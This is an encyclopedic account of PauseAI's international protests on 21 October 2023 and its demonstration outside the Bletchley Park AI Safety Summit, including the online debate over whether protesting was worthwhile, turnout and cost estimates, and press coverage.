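# PauseAI's protests of October and November 2023: the international protest day and the Bletchley Park demonstration

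## How the protest day came about, and the argument over holding it

PauseAI campaigns for a worldwide halt to the training of general AI systems more powerful than existing ones. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in the Netherlands in May 2023. On 21 October that year, the group held protests in several countries, and on 1 November it demonstrated outside the AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on the risks of AI that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire.

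The group's members fear that companies will build superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks) before anyone knows how to control it. They regard this as an existential risk, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many people who shared this fear thought street protests were a poor way to act on it. They debated this with the organisers in October 2023, mostly on two online forums, and the debate is unusually well documented for such small protests.

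### From an open letter to a street corner

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, brought the call for a pause to a wide public two months before PauseAI's first protests. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the end of March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop AI research in general, or the use of products already on the market.

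A second public warning, published on 30 May, was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no policy, so chief executives could sign it and continue training models. PauseAI's organisers would emphasise this.

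By then Meindertsma, who was 31, had started building the movement, and he put his job as chief executive of the software firm Ontola on hold to do it full time. He told Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, that AI was improving faster than alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He went further than the March letter by demanding an end to the roll-out of ever more powerful systems and a treaty for all governments to sign.

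Volpicelli's report for Politico gives the best picture of the group's size. On 23 May five people stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where the company was holding an event on AI. One carried a placard calling a 10 percent extinction risk unacceptable. Another worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation, and a third was a robotics student who would not give his name. PauseAI's Discord server had about 140 members, and Meindertsma said most of them came from AI safety or the tech industry. He had also arranged to see a European Commission official that day, but the meeting did not take place.

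PauseAI's *About Us* page presents Brussels as the group's first public action. That doesn't quite fit PauseAI's separate dated list of protests, which starts with Google DeepMind in London on 19 May and OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. The London organisers had hoped for up to 30 people. In *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, local reporter Foot later described the first demonstration in King's Cross as a "two-man demo".

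The list has eleven entries from 19 May to 11 August, six of them in London and the rest in San Francisco, Brussels, New York, Melbourne and the Netherlands. It marks one as not officially PauseAI's and gives no head counts. Several of the protests were held at other people's events. In Melbourne, PauseAI asked supporters to gather where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a talk, both when the audience arrived and when it left (PauseAI, 2023). On 18 July, PauseAI gathered outside the Foreign Office in London during the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, which the British foreign secretary chaired (PauseAI, 2023). This made sense for a group that could muster five people, since the cameras and officials would be there anyway.

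### The summit as a date and an audience

The AI Safety Summit was the largest such occasion of the year, and PauseAI had asked for something very similar. In its press release for the Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) argued that companies would not give up their competitive position voluntarily, so governments had to impose the pause. It added that no government wanted to be the first to hold back its own industry, so governments had to act together, which required a summit.

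Fifteen days later, the UK government announced a summit in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). There is no sign that the protesters influenced the decision. The announcement does not mention them, but it refers to a warning from "dozens of leading experts" the week before, evidently the extinction statement. The summit's stated purpose was to consider the risks of AI, including those from frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), and to discuss how countries could work together to reduce them. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) later gave the dates as 1 and 2 November and listed the guests as governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers.

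The summit's host, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, did not support a pause, however. At the end of June, PauseAI protested in London over his tweet that his new AI safety taskforce would also "dramatically speed up" British AI capability (PauseAI, 2023). The protesters pointed out that Ian Hogarth, the investor Sunak had chosen to lead the taskforce, had argued in the Financial Times that spring for slowing down. They wanted Sunak to set an example for his guests by pausing development in Britain first.

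Planning for a larger event was under way by late summer. After the group's August demonstration in The Hague, *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*, a newsletter from an allied group, announced international protests "in anticipation of the AI Safety Summit". The organisers settled on 21 October, eleven days before the summit opened. Holly Elmore, who organised the San Francisco protest, called the summit "the perfect opportunity" for a first step towards international regulation. In her announcement, Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, blamed lobbying for the lack of any draft law that would prevent or even delay superintelligence, saying that politicians were mostly meeting the chief executives of AI companies. Protesters could at least show those politicians that somebody else cared. The summit also gave newspapers a reason to cover the protest. The day before it, Foot (2023), in *New Pause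 AI demand for moratorium*, introduced the London event by mentioning the coming meeting of world leaders, which he wrongly placed in London.

### Thirteen questions and one confident answer

The organisers had by then published a list of their own doubts. *The International PauseAI Protest* (Miller, Elmore and joepio, 2023; joepio is Meindertsma's username) appeared on 12 October on the EA Forum, a discussion site of effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and from which many early AI safety campaigners came. The post promoted the protest by setting out seven questions about whether a pause would help and six about whether protesting for one would. The organisers claimed a confident answer to only one of the thirteen, answering "no" to whether the risk from AI is acceptable under the "default scenario". When a reader asked what that scenario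 was, Joseph Miller explained that he meant a world with no pause and no other unlikely development that drastically changes the risk, such as a sudden breakthrough in emulating the human brain.

Much of the doubt about a pause itself concerns hardware overhang. If governments forbid larger training runs for some years while chips keep improving, a lab can buy far more computing power for the same money when the ban ends, and may advance several steps at once instead of one at a time. A sudden advance gives everyone less time to notice problems and react. It might also leave more competitors at the frontier. How serious the danger is depends on how much of AI progress comes from better chips rather than higher spending or better algorithms, and on whether governments could pause hardware too.

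The value of a pause also depends on what alignment researchers need. If they mainly need time, and very capable AI is close, a pause could be worth the overhang. If they can only learn what matters by studying more advanced systems, a pause might use up years in which they learn little, and the crucial period would then go by too fast. Miller and colleagues describe both possibilities without choosing between them. They also ask who would enforce a global pause, whether the United States could impose one alone through its hold on the supply of AI chips, what would have to happen for the pause to end, and whether people working with freely available models on ordinary machines would make it pointless.

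The second list rests on a distinction that is easy to miss. A pause could be a bad policy and yet a good thing to demand, because the demand pushes companies to try harder on safety. Equally, a pause could be a good policy and a bad thing to demand, because the demand turns companies against people who worry about extinction. So the case for protesting needs its own argument. These are the considerations that got most attention:

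- Polarisation. Protests might turn AI safety into a partisan quarrel and so block legislation, though that could happen without them.
- Insider influence. Some people concerned about AI risk had contacts in labs and governments, and protesters might use up the goodwill those contacts depended on. Effective altruism could pay a price too, since most of PauseAI's early members came from it.
- The Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and the public treat as fit for discussion. A loud demand for a pause might make milder rules look moderate. It might also make a pause look like a cause for extremists.
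- People's time. An AI safety researcher who spends a Saturday holding a sign isn't doing research, and may worry that a future employer will hold the sign against them.

Miller and colleagues also wondered whether people should simply say what they believe instead of doing this sort of accounting. They listed the points honestly but didn't weigh them. An undecided reader would finish with one firm premise, that the present course is too dangerous, and no estimate of whether a protest would change it. They more or less conceded this, and closed by arguing that nobody could avoid deciding, since each reader would either attend or not.

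### The case against protesting

The most complete case against came from a reader on LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community, who voted down Elmore's announcement there and gave five reasons:

1. Protest is a "symmetric weapon": it works as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right.
2. A movement builds momentum behind its public position, and cannot easily reverse if, say, it turns out that faster AI development would be safer.
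3. Protests encourage an us-against-them mentality in place of careful one-to-one discussion.
4. Any message that fits on a poster has lost its nuance, so whoever it persuades has changed their mind for the wrong reasons.
5. People with a background in AI safety would do more good by thinking, writing papers and running experiments.

The critic saw one possible defence, that protesters raise awareness, and rejected it on the ground that nearly everyone already knew about the problem.

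Another reader replied to that last point that their well-educated, well-informed acquaintances worried about AI in general but knew of existential risk only from popular fiction. The reader added that people can treat a danger as a remote academic problem or feel that it might affect them personally. Someone who hears the arguments but never sees anybody angry will treat the danger as remote, the reader argued, because they will assume that anyone who truly believed in a near-term catastrophe would be protesting. In this reader's view, the lack of protests gave the false impression that nobody held that belief.

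Polls from that year partly support both sides. In a YouGov survey of April 2023, 69 percent of Americans at least somewhat supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, so the public knew something about the subject. But in another survey, fewer than half a percent named AI as the most important political issue, which looks like the remote sort of awareness the reply described. The polls don't show that a protest would turn it into the other sort, and the reader offered no evidence that it would.

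In her announcement, Elmore responded to the objection about time. She argued that supporters can substitute money or advice for many kinds of help, but not for physical presence, and that people instinctively understand the concern a crowd shows. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a protest of a few dozen people is worth the Saturday they spend on it.

### What the campaign against modified crops suggested

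AI protests had no track record, so people looked to other movements. One researcher, on a summer project with the Existential Risk Alliance, examined whether protesters could get the United States to pause on its own within about five years. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours studying the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops and surveyed six historians. The researcher disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

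The campaign against GM crops was an encouraging precedent in some ways. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to the crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, and by the end of the decade Europe had in effect stopped approving new ones. The campaigners beat a rich industry without huge marches. The researcher found no demonstrations in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people, but small stunts, such as activists in superhero costumes taking over the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto, drew plenty of press.

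But the campaigners also had help that PauseAI lacked. Several events shocked the public within about a year, including mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though neither was logically connected to GM food. Sympathetic parties, especially the Greens, sat in several national governments. No party in power wanted an AI pause. A politician who believed that powerful AI was near might even oppose one for fear that China would develop it first. The researcher thought this lack of allies outweighed the reasons for optimism and that a pause was unlikely in the short run. Protesters might still widen the Overton window or push companies into particular safety measures.

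The researcher advised protesters to talk less about probabilities, such as the "10 percent" on the Brussels placard, and more about the injustice of a few executives deciding for everyone, even though some of them admitted the danger. The researcher acknowledged that AI protesters, unlike the opponents of Monsanto, had friends inside the companies and might lose them by casting the companies as villains. Treating the companies as villains is also close to what the LessWrong critic meant by tribalism.

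One reader pointed out that most plant scientists think Europe's restrictions on GM crops were a mistake, and the researcher agreed that Europe had over-regulated. If so, the best precedent for the power of small protests is also a good example of the critic's symmetric weapon. It is evidence that protesters can win, but not that they tend to win when they are right. PauseAI's supporters had to rely on the arguments about AI itself for that part of their case.

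### Elmore and Miles

The fullest exchange on the subject was between Elmore and Rob Miles, who had both been at a September protest outside Meta's San Francisco office over the company's release of its models. Elmore had trained in evolutionary biology, worked at a think tank and been around animal-welfare campaigns all her life. Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety. A LessWrong user called jacobjacob, who had not made up his own mind, brought them together, and the three published their conversation as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* shortly before the October protest.

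Miles's sign at Meta had read "Careful Now", partly because he could think of little else that he fully endorsed and that would fit on a sign. It felt almost dishonest to him to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20 percent chance of making things worse. Elmore replied that nobody hears a slogan as a detailed policy, and that people take "Pause AI" to mean that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option. She said advocates can often push only in a general direction, not for an exact policy, and that a broad statement can still be true. She also wanted to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that their systems were safe before going ahead.

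Miles and Elmore differed over how much to oppose. Miles thought most AI was good and that society could correct its faults in the usual way, by letting companies release products and then complaining. He made an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it might pursue its own goals, whereas ordinary technology gives people more of what they want. He therefore disliked mixing extinction with job losses and other familiar complaints, because opponents would answer the weakest point and appear to have won. Elmore doubted that this rule of debate applied to campaigning, and she wanted to pause both development and deployment.

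By the middle of the conversation Miles accepted that a pause would be better than no pause, but he was still not convinced that *advocating* one would leave the world better off. He said a technical problem can be taken apart piece by piece, while politics gives so little feedback that he could not tell whether a given action would help or do harm. Elmore mentioned a co-organiser of the October protest who was unsure about a pause but fairly sure about advocating one. Elmore herself doubted that the technical route was easier. She said that in biology the same protocol can fail sixty times and then suddenly work, and she thought there might be only about five years left to solve alignment.

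The disagreement was rooted in temperament, as Miles openly acknowledged. He compared careful reasoning to work in a clean room, where one stray particle ruins the product, and politics to mud wrestling. In his view, a person who argues to win may phrase things for effect, forget having done so, and end up believing the distorted version. Elmore thought people could switch between the two modes, and that rationalists were needlessly afraid of politics contaminating their reasoning. She said it hurt her feelings that many people shared Miles's sense of activism as dumb and overconfident, because she wanted to be accurate too. Some people had warned her early on that protesting might corrupt people by being too enjoyable, but she had found it hard and mostly no fun. Open-source developers were hostile, and people who would not organise anything themselves kept giving her advice.

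The readers who replied to Elmore and Miles on LessWrong mostly discussed the same trade-off. One argued that the movement would lose engineers' support if it simplified its message, and that quiet policy work was already producing results. Another thought that trying to steer government policy precisely was hopeless, but that a crude push in the right direction might be enough to slow things down. A third asked why Russia and China would not overtake countries that paused, an objection the two speakers had not discussed.

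Miles's view shifted somewhat, though neither speaker converted the other. He came to suspect that the rationalists' reluctance even to consider advocacy was a failure of rationality by their own standards, but he was not fully convinced. When Elmore said that many people stayed away for fear of harming their job prospects, Miles called that cowardice. He still did not want to organise protests himself, but he wanted somebody to do it.

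## The protests of 21 October 2023

The protesters demanded that policymakers not let any company build a superintelligence and that AI companies say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. They also demanded that the people invited to the AI Safety Summit put safety ahead of economic growth and "be the adult in the room". Elmore published these demands the day before the protests, and PauseAI (2023) reused them for the demonstration at Bletchley Park.

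The demand to companies was milder than PauseAI's name suggests, since it did not tell them to stop training models. PauseAI reasoned that many people in the industry were afraid of AI but stuck in a race. A company that could not stop alone could still declare that it would rather not build superintelligence if there were a workable way to avoid it. The organisers had in mind the executives who had signed statements about extinction and continued their work as before.

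They wanted policymakers to do much more, through regulations and hardware restrictions that apply before training starts. They argued that once a developer has achieved a new capability, its spread is very hard to control. People can copy or steal a trained model's file, so a regulator who waits to inspect the finished model may be too late.

In its press release, PauseAI (2023) reduced its demands to a ban on creating superintelligent AI, and admitted that the summit was unlikely to deliver one. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had already said that a pause would be "premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls". Meindertsma replied in the release that he was glad Britain was taking the lead but saw too little urgency. He said that forecasters in 2020 had expected human-level AI in 2055, and that the average prediction was now 2026.

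The organisers also appealed to public opinion, citing polls in which over 70 percent of people wanted to slow AI down and over 60 percent wanted governments to prevent superintelligence. A British poll by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI, published shortly before the summit, similarly found that 60 percent supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The organisers' claim that human extinction was "likely" had weaker support, because the average estimates they cited were between 14 and 40 percent, all below even odds.

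At least one sympathetic reader thought the demands were too weak. The reader wanted to share Elmore's announcement with regular protesters but expected them to find a halt at the level of GPT-4 "ridiculously lightweight". The reader expected them to ask why the group did not also demand that OpenAI delete GPT-4, or why it wanted a pause and not a permanent stop. The reader shared the announcement anyway.

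### Why training came before chips

A LessWrong reader asked why PauseAI's campaign concentrated on scaling, the growing expenditure on training, rather than on chips or algorithms. The reader only mildly favoured slower scaling but strongly favoured stopping hardware development. Algorithms would probably be harder to regulate than scaling or hardware.

Two possible reasons came up in the discussion. The public can see the danger in a huge training run more easily than in a chip factory, so scaling makes a better political message. And halting the largest training runs would probably improve safety the most over the next two years for a given amount of economic damage. A hardware pause might reduce that risk more robustly, but only if it were drastic. In one version, governments would stop production of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, buy back the chips already sold, lock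 them up or destroy them, ban better ones, and perhaps nationalise Nvidia to dismantle most of it. The person who described this admitted it would be expensive, but thought weaker measures to slow hardware would still do good.

Elmore answered that she planned to campaign on hardware later, seeking both voluntary agreements with companies and regulation. The October protest addressed governments going to the summit, and she thought limiting the computing power used in training was the most immediate way for them to deal with frontier models. She expected any such limit to require tracking chips. Slower hardware progress would also help with enforcement, because better chips make it easier for someone to illegally gather enough of them to train something dangerous.

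Her answer matters for the hardware overhang objection because the policy Elmore postponed is the one that would make a training pause safer. Asking for a training limit first was still sensible campaigning, since a few dozen people with signs were more likely to get delegates to discuss that than the dismantling of Nvidia.

### Six, seven or eight countries

The organisers gave three different counts of countries in the days before the protest. Miller and colleagues announced seven on 12 October, without listing them. The press release gave eight. It is undated, but it describes the summit as two weeks away, which places it around 18 October. On 20 October, Elmore announced seven locations in six countries. An earlier list appeared in a September newsletter by an allied group, Campaign for AI Safety (2023).

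| Place | Campaign for AI Safety, September | PauseAI press release | Elmore, 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | yes | yes | yes |
| London | yes | yes | yes |
| The Hague | yes | yes | yes |
| Jerusalem | yes | yes | no |
| Germany | yes (no city) | yes (Berlin) | no |
| Brussels | yes | no | no |
| Italy | yes (no city) | no | no |
| Melbourne | no | yes | yes |
| Ottawa | no | yes | yes |
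| Copenhagen | no | yes | yes |
| Boston | no | no | yes |
| Countries | 7 | 8 | 6 |

The September newsletter covers seven countries, so Miller and colleagues may have taken their figure from that plan, though they don't say so. By the eve of the protest, only San Francisco, London and The Hague remained of the newsletter's locations. Jerusalem and Berlin had been in the press release but were missing from Elmore's list. Israel had been at war for two weeks by then, which may be why the Jerusalem protest was cancelled, but the announcements don't explain either change. Boston was added, which increased the number of locations but not the number of countries.

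PauseAI never reconciled these counts. A surviving copy of its protest page has the seven locations at the top and the eight-country press release further down, so a journalist could have taken either number from it. Six countries is the better figure for what the organisers intended on the eve of the event, because Elmore's list is the latest one with a date. Another group, Align the World, organised the Ottawa protest, which may be why Elmore credited "PauseAI and collaborators".

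All of these are plans. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) confirmed in a newsletter after the event that the protests had taken place and had included speeches. It directed readers to highlights on LinkedIn but didn't name the cities or give attendance figures. PauseAI's list of past protests has one line for the day, "International protest". San Francisco is the only location with first-hand accounts, from Elmore and at least two other attendees. Elmore also posted photographs and a two-minute video.

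The evidence for a Copenhagen protest is indirect. The organiser of a protest there in early 2025 advertised it as the second PauseAI protest in the city, so there had been an earlier one, but it could have been in October 2023 or at some point in the following year. For The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Boston, the only evidence is the announcements and the newsletter's general statement. The evidence for Berlin and Jerusalem is weaker, since the organisers had apparently dropped both.

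San Francisco seems to be the only city with a published head count. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) recalled that when he began working mostly on the British group, about a year earlier, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. If he was counting the protests of 2023, fewer than 50 people came to Parliament Square in London on 21 October. He also wrote that London had consistently hosted larger protests than any other city. This might suggest a turnout at least equal to San Francisco's, but he was describing several years of protests, so it doesn't establish the turnout that day.

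A worldwide total therefore cannot be calculated. Before the protest, Elmore called it the largest AI safety protest to date, and PauseAI expected it to be the largest ever for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". The claim is believable, mainly because earlier protests were so small, such as the one in Brussels with five people.

### Two hours in San Francisco

The best account is by an attendee who answered a request for news on LessWrong. About 30 to 40 people came, and the protest lasted two hours. The attendee had "a decent time" and thought passers-by were fairly sympathetic. Perhaps one group in four took a flier, and drivers occasionally honked in support. The attendee thought the event was well within the range of what people regard as a normal protest.

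The attendee guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest as they walked or drove past. That is 17 to 25 people a minute, which is possible on a busy street with traffic. The estimate does not show how many of them read a sign or remembered it the next day. The attendee did not know what being seen by these people would achieve, or whether the protest had any effect.

The attendee already knew about 80 percent of the 30 to 40 protesters in person, from the Bay Area's rationalist, effective altruist and AI alignment circles. Some of the other six to eight may have belonged to the same circles, so there may have been even fewer newcomers. The attendee concluded that PauseAI had not yet started an independent protest movement, but thought the event was valuable mostly for the chance that it would grow into something much larger, which seemed "at least plausible".

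The makeup of the crowd matters more than its size. Elmore had argued beforehand that people instinctively understand a crowd as a sign of concern, and that could still hold for passers-by, who could not tell that the protesters mostly knew one another. A politician who wanted to know whether voters cared would have learned less from the protest. Most of the protesters had worried about AI for professional or social reasons before PauseAI existed, so their presence was weak evidence that the wider public would turn out.

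Elmore was happier with the San Francisco protest, writing that it "went great", though she accepted that its true impact was hard to judge so soon. She also thought that most people who hear a protest's message do so afterwards, through shared pictures and video. If so, the attendee's estimate of passers-by could be far too low as a measure of reach. But Elmore gave no viewing figures, and a video that circulates mainly among her supporters would also reach few new people.

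### What the afternoon cost

Elmore said that the San Francisco protest and a September protest at Meta had each cost around $2,000, not counting her salary, and that at this price she would "call them pretty successful already". The attendee objected that the protesters bore most of the cost. The attendee thought that many of them had time worth $100 an hour or more, and that the realistic figure was above $10,000.

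Neither of them showed the calculation. For 35 people, the middle of the attendee's range, two hours at $100 an hour come to $7,000, or $9,000 with Elmore's expenses. The attendee's total is a little higher. Counting 40 people would bring the sum to exactly $10,000, and adding some travel time or using a higher hourly rate would also make up the difference. The table shows the result for 35 people with their time valued at the full rate, half the rate, and zero. The last column divides each total by the 2,000 to 3,000 people who may have noticed the protest.

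| Value of an hour | Protesters' time | Total with $2,000 expenses | Cost per passer-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7,000 | $9,000 | $3.00 to $4.50 |
| $50 | $3,500 | $5,500 | $1.83 to $2.75 |
| Nothing | $0 | $2,000 | $0.67 to $1.00 |

The half rate comes from one of the replies. Several people doubted that a Saturday afternoon was worth a professional's full hourly pay. One asked whether the attendee would otherwise have stayed at home and earned the money. The attendee said yes, more or less, and added that protesting was more tiring than ordinary work. Each hour of it had probably displaced more than an hour of work, the attendee said. If each hour displaced an hour and a half, the time of 35 people would cost $10,500 before expenses.

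Another person pointed out that salaried staff are not contractors, and that an extra weekend hour has little effect on whether they get a raise or lose their job. The attendee was willing to debate the multiplier but still wanted the time counted, being fairly sure that most people there had worked less that weekend because they went. The person who suggested the half rate reasoned that work done after the first forty hours of a week is about half as productive. This writer had also been at the protest and disagreed that going was simply a cost, saying that people who gave up social time got a small adventure in exchange. The writer felt stronger for having said in public what they believed, and in retrospect would have paid quite a bit of money to be there.

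Elmore then said that this was why she had written "financially cheap". She accepted that protests take a lot of volunteers' time and that an organiser has to work hard to persuade them to come, and argued that this effort is part of what makes a demonstration effective. She still suspected that she was the only person the protest had seriously kept from doing something else.

The attendee had the stronger argument about accounting. If alignment researchers are as scarce as both sides believed, their time should be counted, and so should Elmore's salary, which would raise every total in the table. The reply about enjoyment is a fair correction, but its force depends on who attends, since protesting is a greater burden for someone who finds it exhausting than for someone who would have paid to go. The disputed totals range from roughly $2,000 to $12,500, and the benefit is uncertain by much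 more than that. Whether the protest was worthwhile depends more on whether it started a movement or was forgotten within days than on whether it cost 67 cents or $4.50 a head.

### A preview in the local paper

Before the protest, one LessWrong reader predicted that some people would show up, that a few local news outlets might mention it, and that "within a week it will be forgotten". The surviving press coverage roughly matches that prediction. The clearest piece is Foot's preview in the Westminster Extra, a local London paper, which appeared the day before and so can't confirm that anyone came. It gave the time and place as 2 p.m. in Parliament Square Gardens and described the event as the group's "biggest protest yet".

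Foot interviewed Alistair Stewart, one of the founders of PauseAI in Britain, who listed many more worries than the press release did. Stewart began with job losses, disinformation and the erosion of trust in democracy. He then moved to courts that use AI in sentencing, cyberattacks, governments that use cheap surveillance to become totalitarian, and finally an AI takeover that could end in human extinction. He said extinction was "maybe" no more concerning than totalitarianism. Miles had warned Elmore against mixing extinction with more familiar complaints. Stewart's mix probably made the story easier for a local paper to run, but a reader could have finished it without realising that the group's central demand was a ban on superintelligence.

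Stewart said he had become slightly more optimistic about politicians because the British government seemed to take the matter more seriously than others did, but that the protesters' job was to say it was still not enough. Foot's article ends with a statement from Paul Scully, the technology minister, who praised Britain's AI Standards Hub and did not address the proposed moratorium.

PauseAI's list of media coverage, as it stood in early 2024, suggests that the protests received little. It includes coverage of the Brussels protest by Politico and Euronews, and of a February 2024 protest at OpenAI by three outlets, but no entry is labelled as a report on 21 October. Some other entries, such as a Wired article on the group and its protests, may mention the day, so the list doesn't prove that national papers ignored it. In the days after the protests, Elmore still hoped for coverage, because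 most of the reports on the Meta protest had taken up to two weeks to appear.

London's journalists and police had a far larger event to deal with that Saturday. WNYC's *Protesters pack London streets demanding an end to the siege of Gaza* (2023) reported that police had a thousand officers on duty and estimated that up to 100,000 people marched to Whitehall, the street that leads to Parliament Square. There is no evidence that the march reduced coverage of PauseAI, and editors might have ignored a protest of fewer than 50 people on any other weekend.

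## The demonstration at Bletchley Park

About 150 people attended the two-day AI Safety Summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They were ministers and officials, company executives, academics and some people from civil society groups. PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* named the president of the European Commission and the UN secretary-general among the guests, along with executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Elon Musk and the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, also came, and China sent a vice-minister. The first day had eight roundtables on the risks of frontier AI and how to respond to them. World leaders met the companies on the second day.

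Clifford had already called a pause premature and said he expected no hard controls. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk for her was "missing out" on what AI could offer. She said that if ministers frightened people too much, the health service and the transport network would not adopt AI.

Although its members were about to protest outside the gate, PauseAI's release for 1 November was friendly to the government. PauseAI (2023) praised Britain for acknowledging nearly every risk from AI, investing £100 million in AI safety, organising the summit and announcing an AI Safety Institute. It then called for an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development, and repeated its three demands from 21 October.

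The group's main complaint was again the lack of urgency. PauseAI inferred from a government paper from the week before that Britain expected to have many years to prepare for AGI, and objected that the estimates behind it were older than ChatGPT. Over eighteen months, the predicted date of the first AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved 21 years earlier. A forecast that changes so quickly is a poor guide to the actual date, but the change still meant that the government could not safely assume it had many years.

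The release is less clear about whether PauseAI wanted a halt to all frontier research and development, as in its introduction, or a ban on superintelligence, as in the press statement further down. The demands differ because a company could obey the ban and still train larger models for years.

### Outside the fence

The fullest eyewitness account appeared in a local London paper, the Islington Tribune. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, found road blocks on the way to the park and high metal fences around it, and never got close enough to see the grass. Dozens of police officers patrolled the edge of the site in heavy rain, on foot, bicycles and horses.

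One placard had the words "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". Kabir Kumar, a protester, told Rowley about his eight-year-old sister. He wanted her to live to be an adult and did not think the world was on track for that. He expected any AI smarter than humans to take the resources people need, or to make the planet unliveable because it did not care about them. His example, an AI that creates a nuclear winter to cool its servers, was the kind of weak point that Miles had expected opponents to pick out.

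John Angus, a resident who was walking past, told Rowley that the town had no work, only nail bars and takeaways, and that he reckoned AI would take over, as in *The Terminator*. Another protester, Gideon Futerman, said that people young and old had given the group many messages of support during the day.

Futerman was talking to TIME's correspondent at the summit. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, described "a small coterie of protesters" with banners and placards outside the front gate. Neither reporter gave a turnout figure, and PauseAI's page for the event doesn't have one either, so Perrigo's description is the closest substitute.

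There is also no sign that any delegate noticed the protesters. Perrigo quoted half a dozen people from inside the summit, but none mentioned the protest, and neither do the official summaries. Delegates may have passed the placards on their way in, but nobody seems to have recorded it.

### A pause in the conference room

The delegates did discuss a pause, however, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of short summaries of the first day's roundtables. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the roundtable on losing control of frontier AI. Its participants thought that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule one out for future models. They thought more substantive action might be suitable in the near term, including tighter restrictions or "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier development. They added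 that this would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting around it.

The sentence was cautious, and the government published the document as the summit's chair, not as its own policy. Still, the sentence went further than Clifford had. Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit* reported the discussion that week, so readers could learn that ministers had at least discussed a pause.

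The protesters probably can't take credit for it, because several people who had called for a pause were on the guest list and the subject could have come up without the protest. Musk, who had signed the March open letter, sat quietly through the session on loss of control, according to Bloomberg. One attendee said the session was nicknamed the "Group of Death". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had also called for a pause, attended the summit too.

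Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran the start-up Inflection AI, said at a press conference that he disagreed with calls for a pause. He saw no evidence that models of GPT-4's size did catastrophic harm. But he thought the industry would have to consider a pause very seriously at some point in the next five years, as models grew 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger. He did not give the support in principle that PauseAI wanted from companies, but he came closer to it than the summit's organisers had.

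### Three articles against forty-nine entries

PauseAI says on its page that New Scientist covered the protest, but gives no title. The magazine published at least two pieces on the summit, one about the governments' declaration and one about critics who called the event a photo opportunity. It is unclear which piece PauseAI meant or how much of it was about the protest.

PauseAI's list was incomplete, since the Islington Tribune and TIME had both quoted protesters. Rowley's short Tribune article gave them much of its space, while Perrigo's long TIME article gave them one paragraph but had far more readers. Perrigo also described the group as wanting a "temporary pause" on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a milder demand than the indefinite halt in the release.

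The organisers of a civil society open letter had several times as much coverage as PauseAI is known to have had, even after a generous discount for duplicates. Their log, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 numbered entries for the week from 30 October, including the Financial Times, the Guardian and the BBC's main television news programmes. The number is somewhat inflated because ABC News, the Houston Chronicle and an industrial trade site are listed separately, though they carried what looks like the same agency report, and so are the Economic Times, Africanews and TRT World. But a single entry covers eight regional BBC radio stations.

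Timing seems to explain part of the gap. The letter came out two days before the summit, with an exclusive in the Financial Times, when journalists were writing previews and needed critics to quote. The protesters arrived on the same day as Musk, when the governments also issued their declaration. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners also backed the letter, whereas PauseAI's protest consisted of a few people at a gate.

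Connected by Data, which campaigns to give communities a say over data, coordinated the letter with the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress. Connected by Data's newsletter, *Data Policy Digest*, later collected links to a very large number of events, speeches and articles from the week, but PauseAI's demonstration is not among them. The compilers were mainly looking for events with a film or transcript, so the omission may not indicate much about the protest's importance, but someone relying on the newsletter would not have known about it.

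### What the letter's signatories wanted

The signatories, who included human rights groups, trade union bodies and academics, told Sunak that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. In the press release, which FE News published as *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, they complained of a "closed door event" dominated by large technology companies. They thought the summit focused on speculative risks and neglected threats "in the here and now", and they wanted workers, communities and civil society groups to take part in the decisions.

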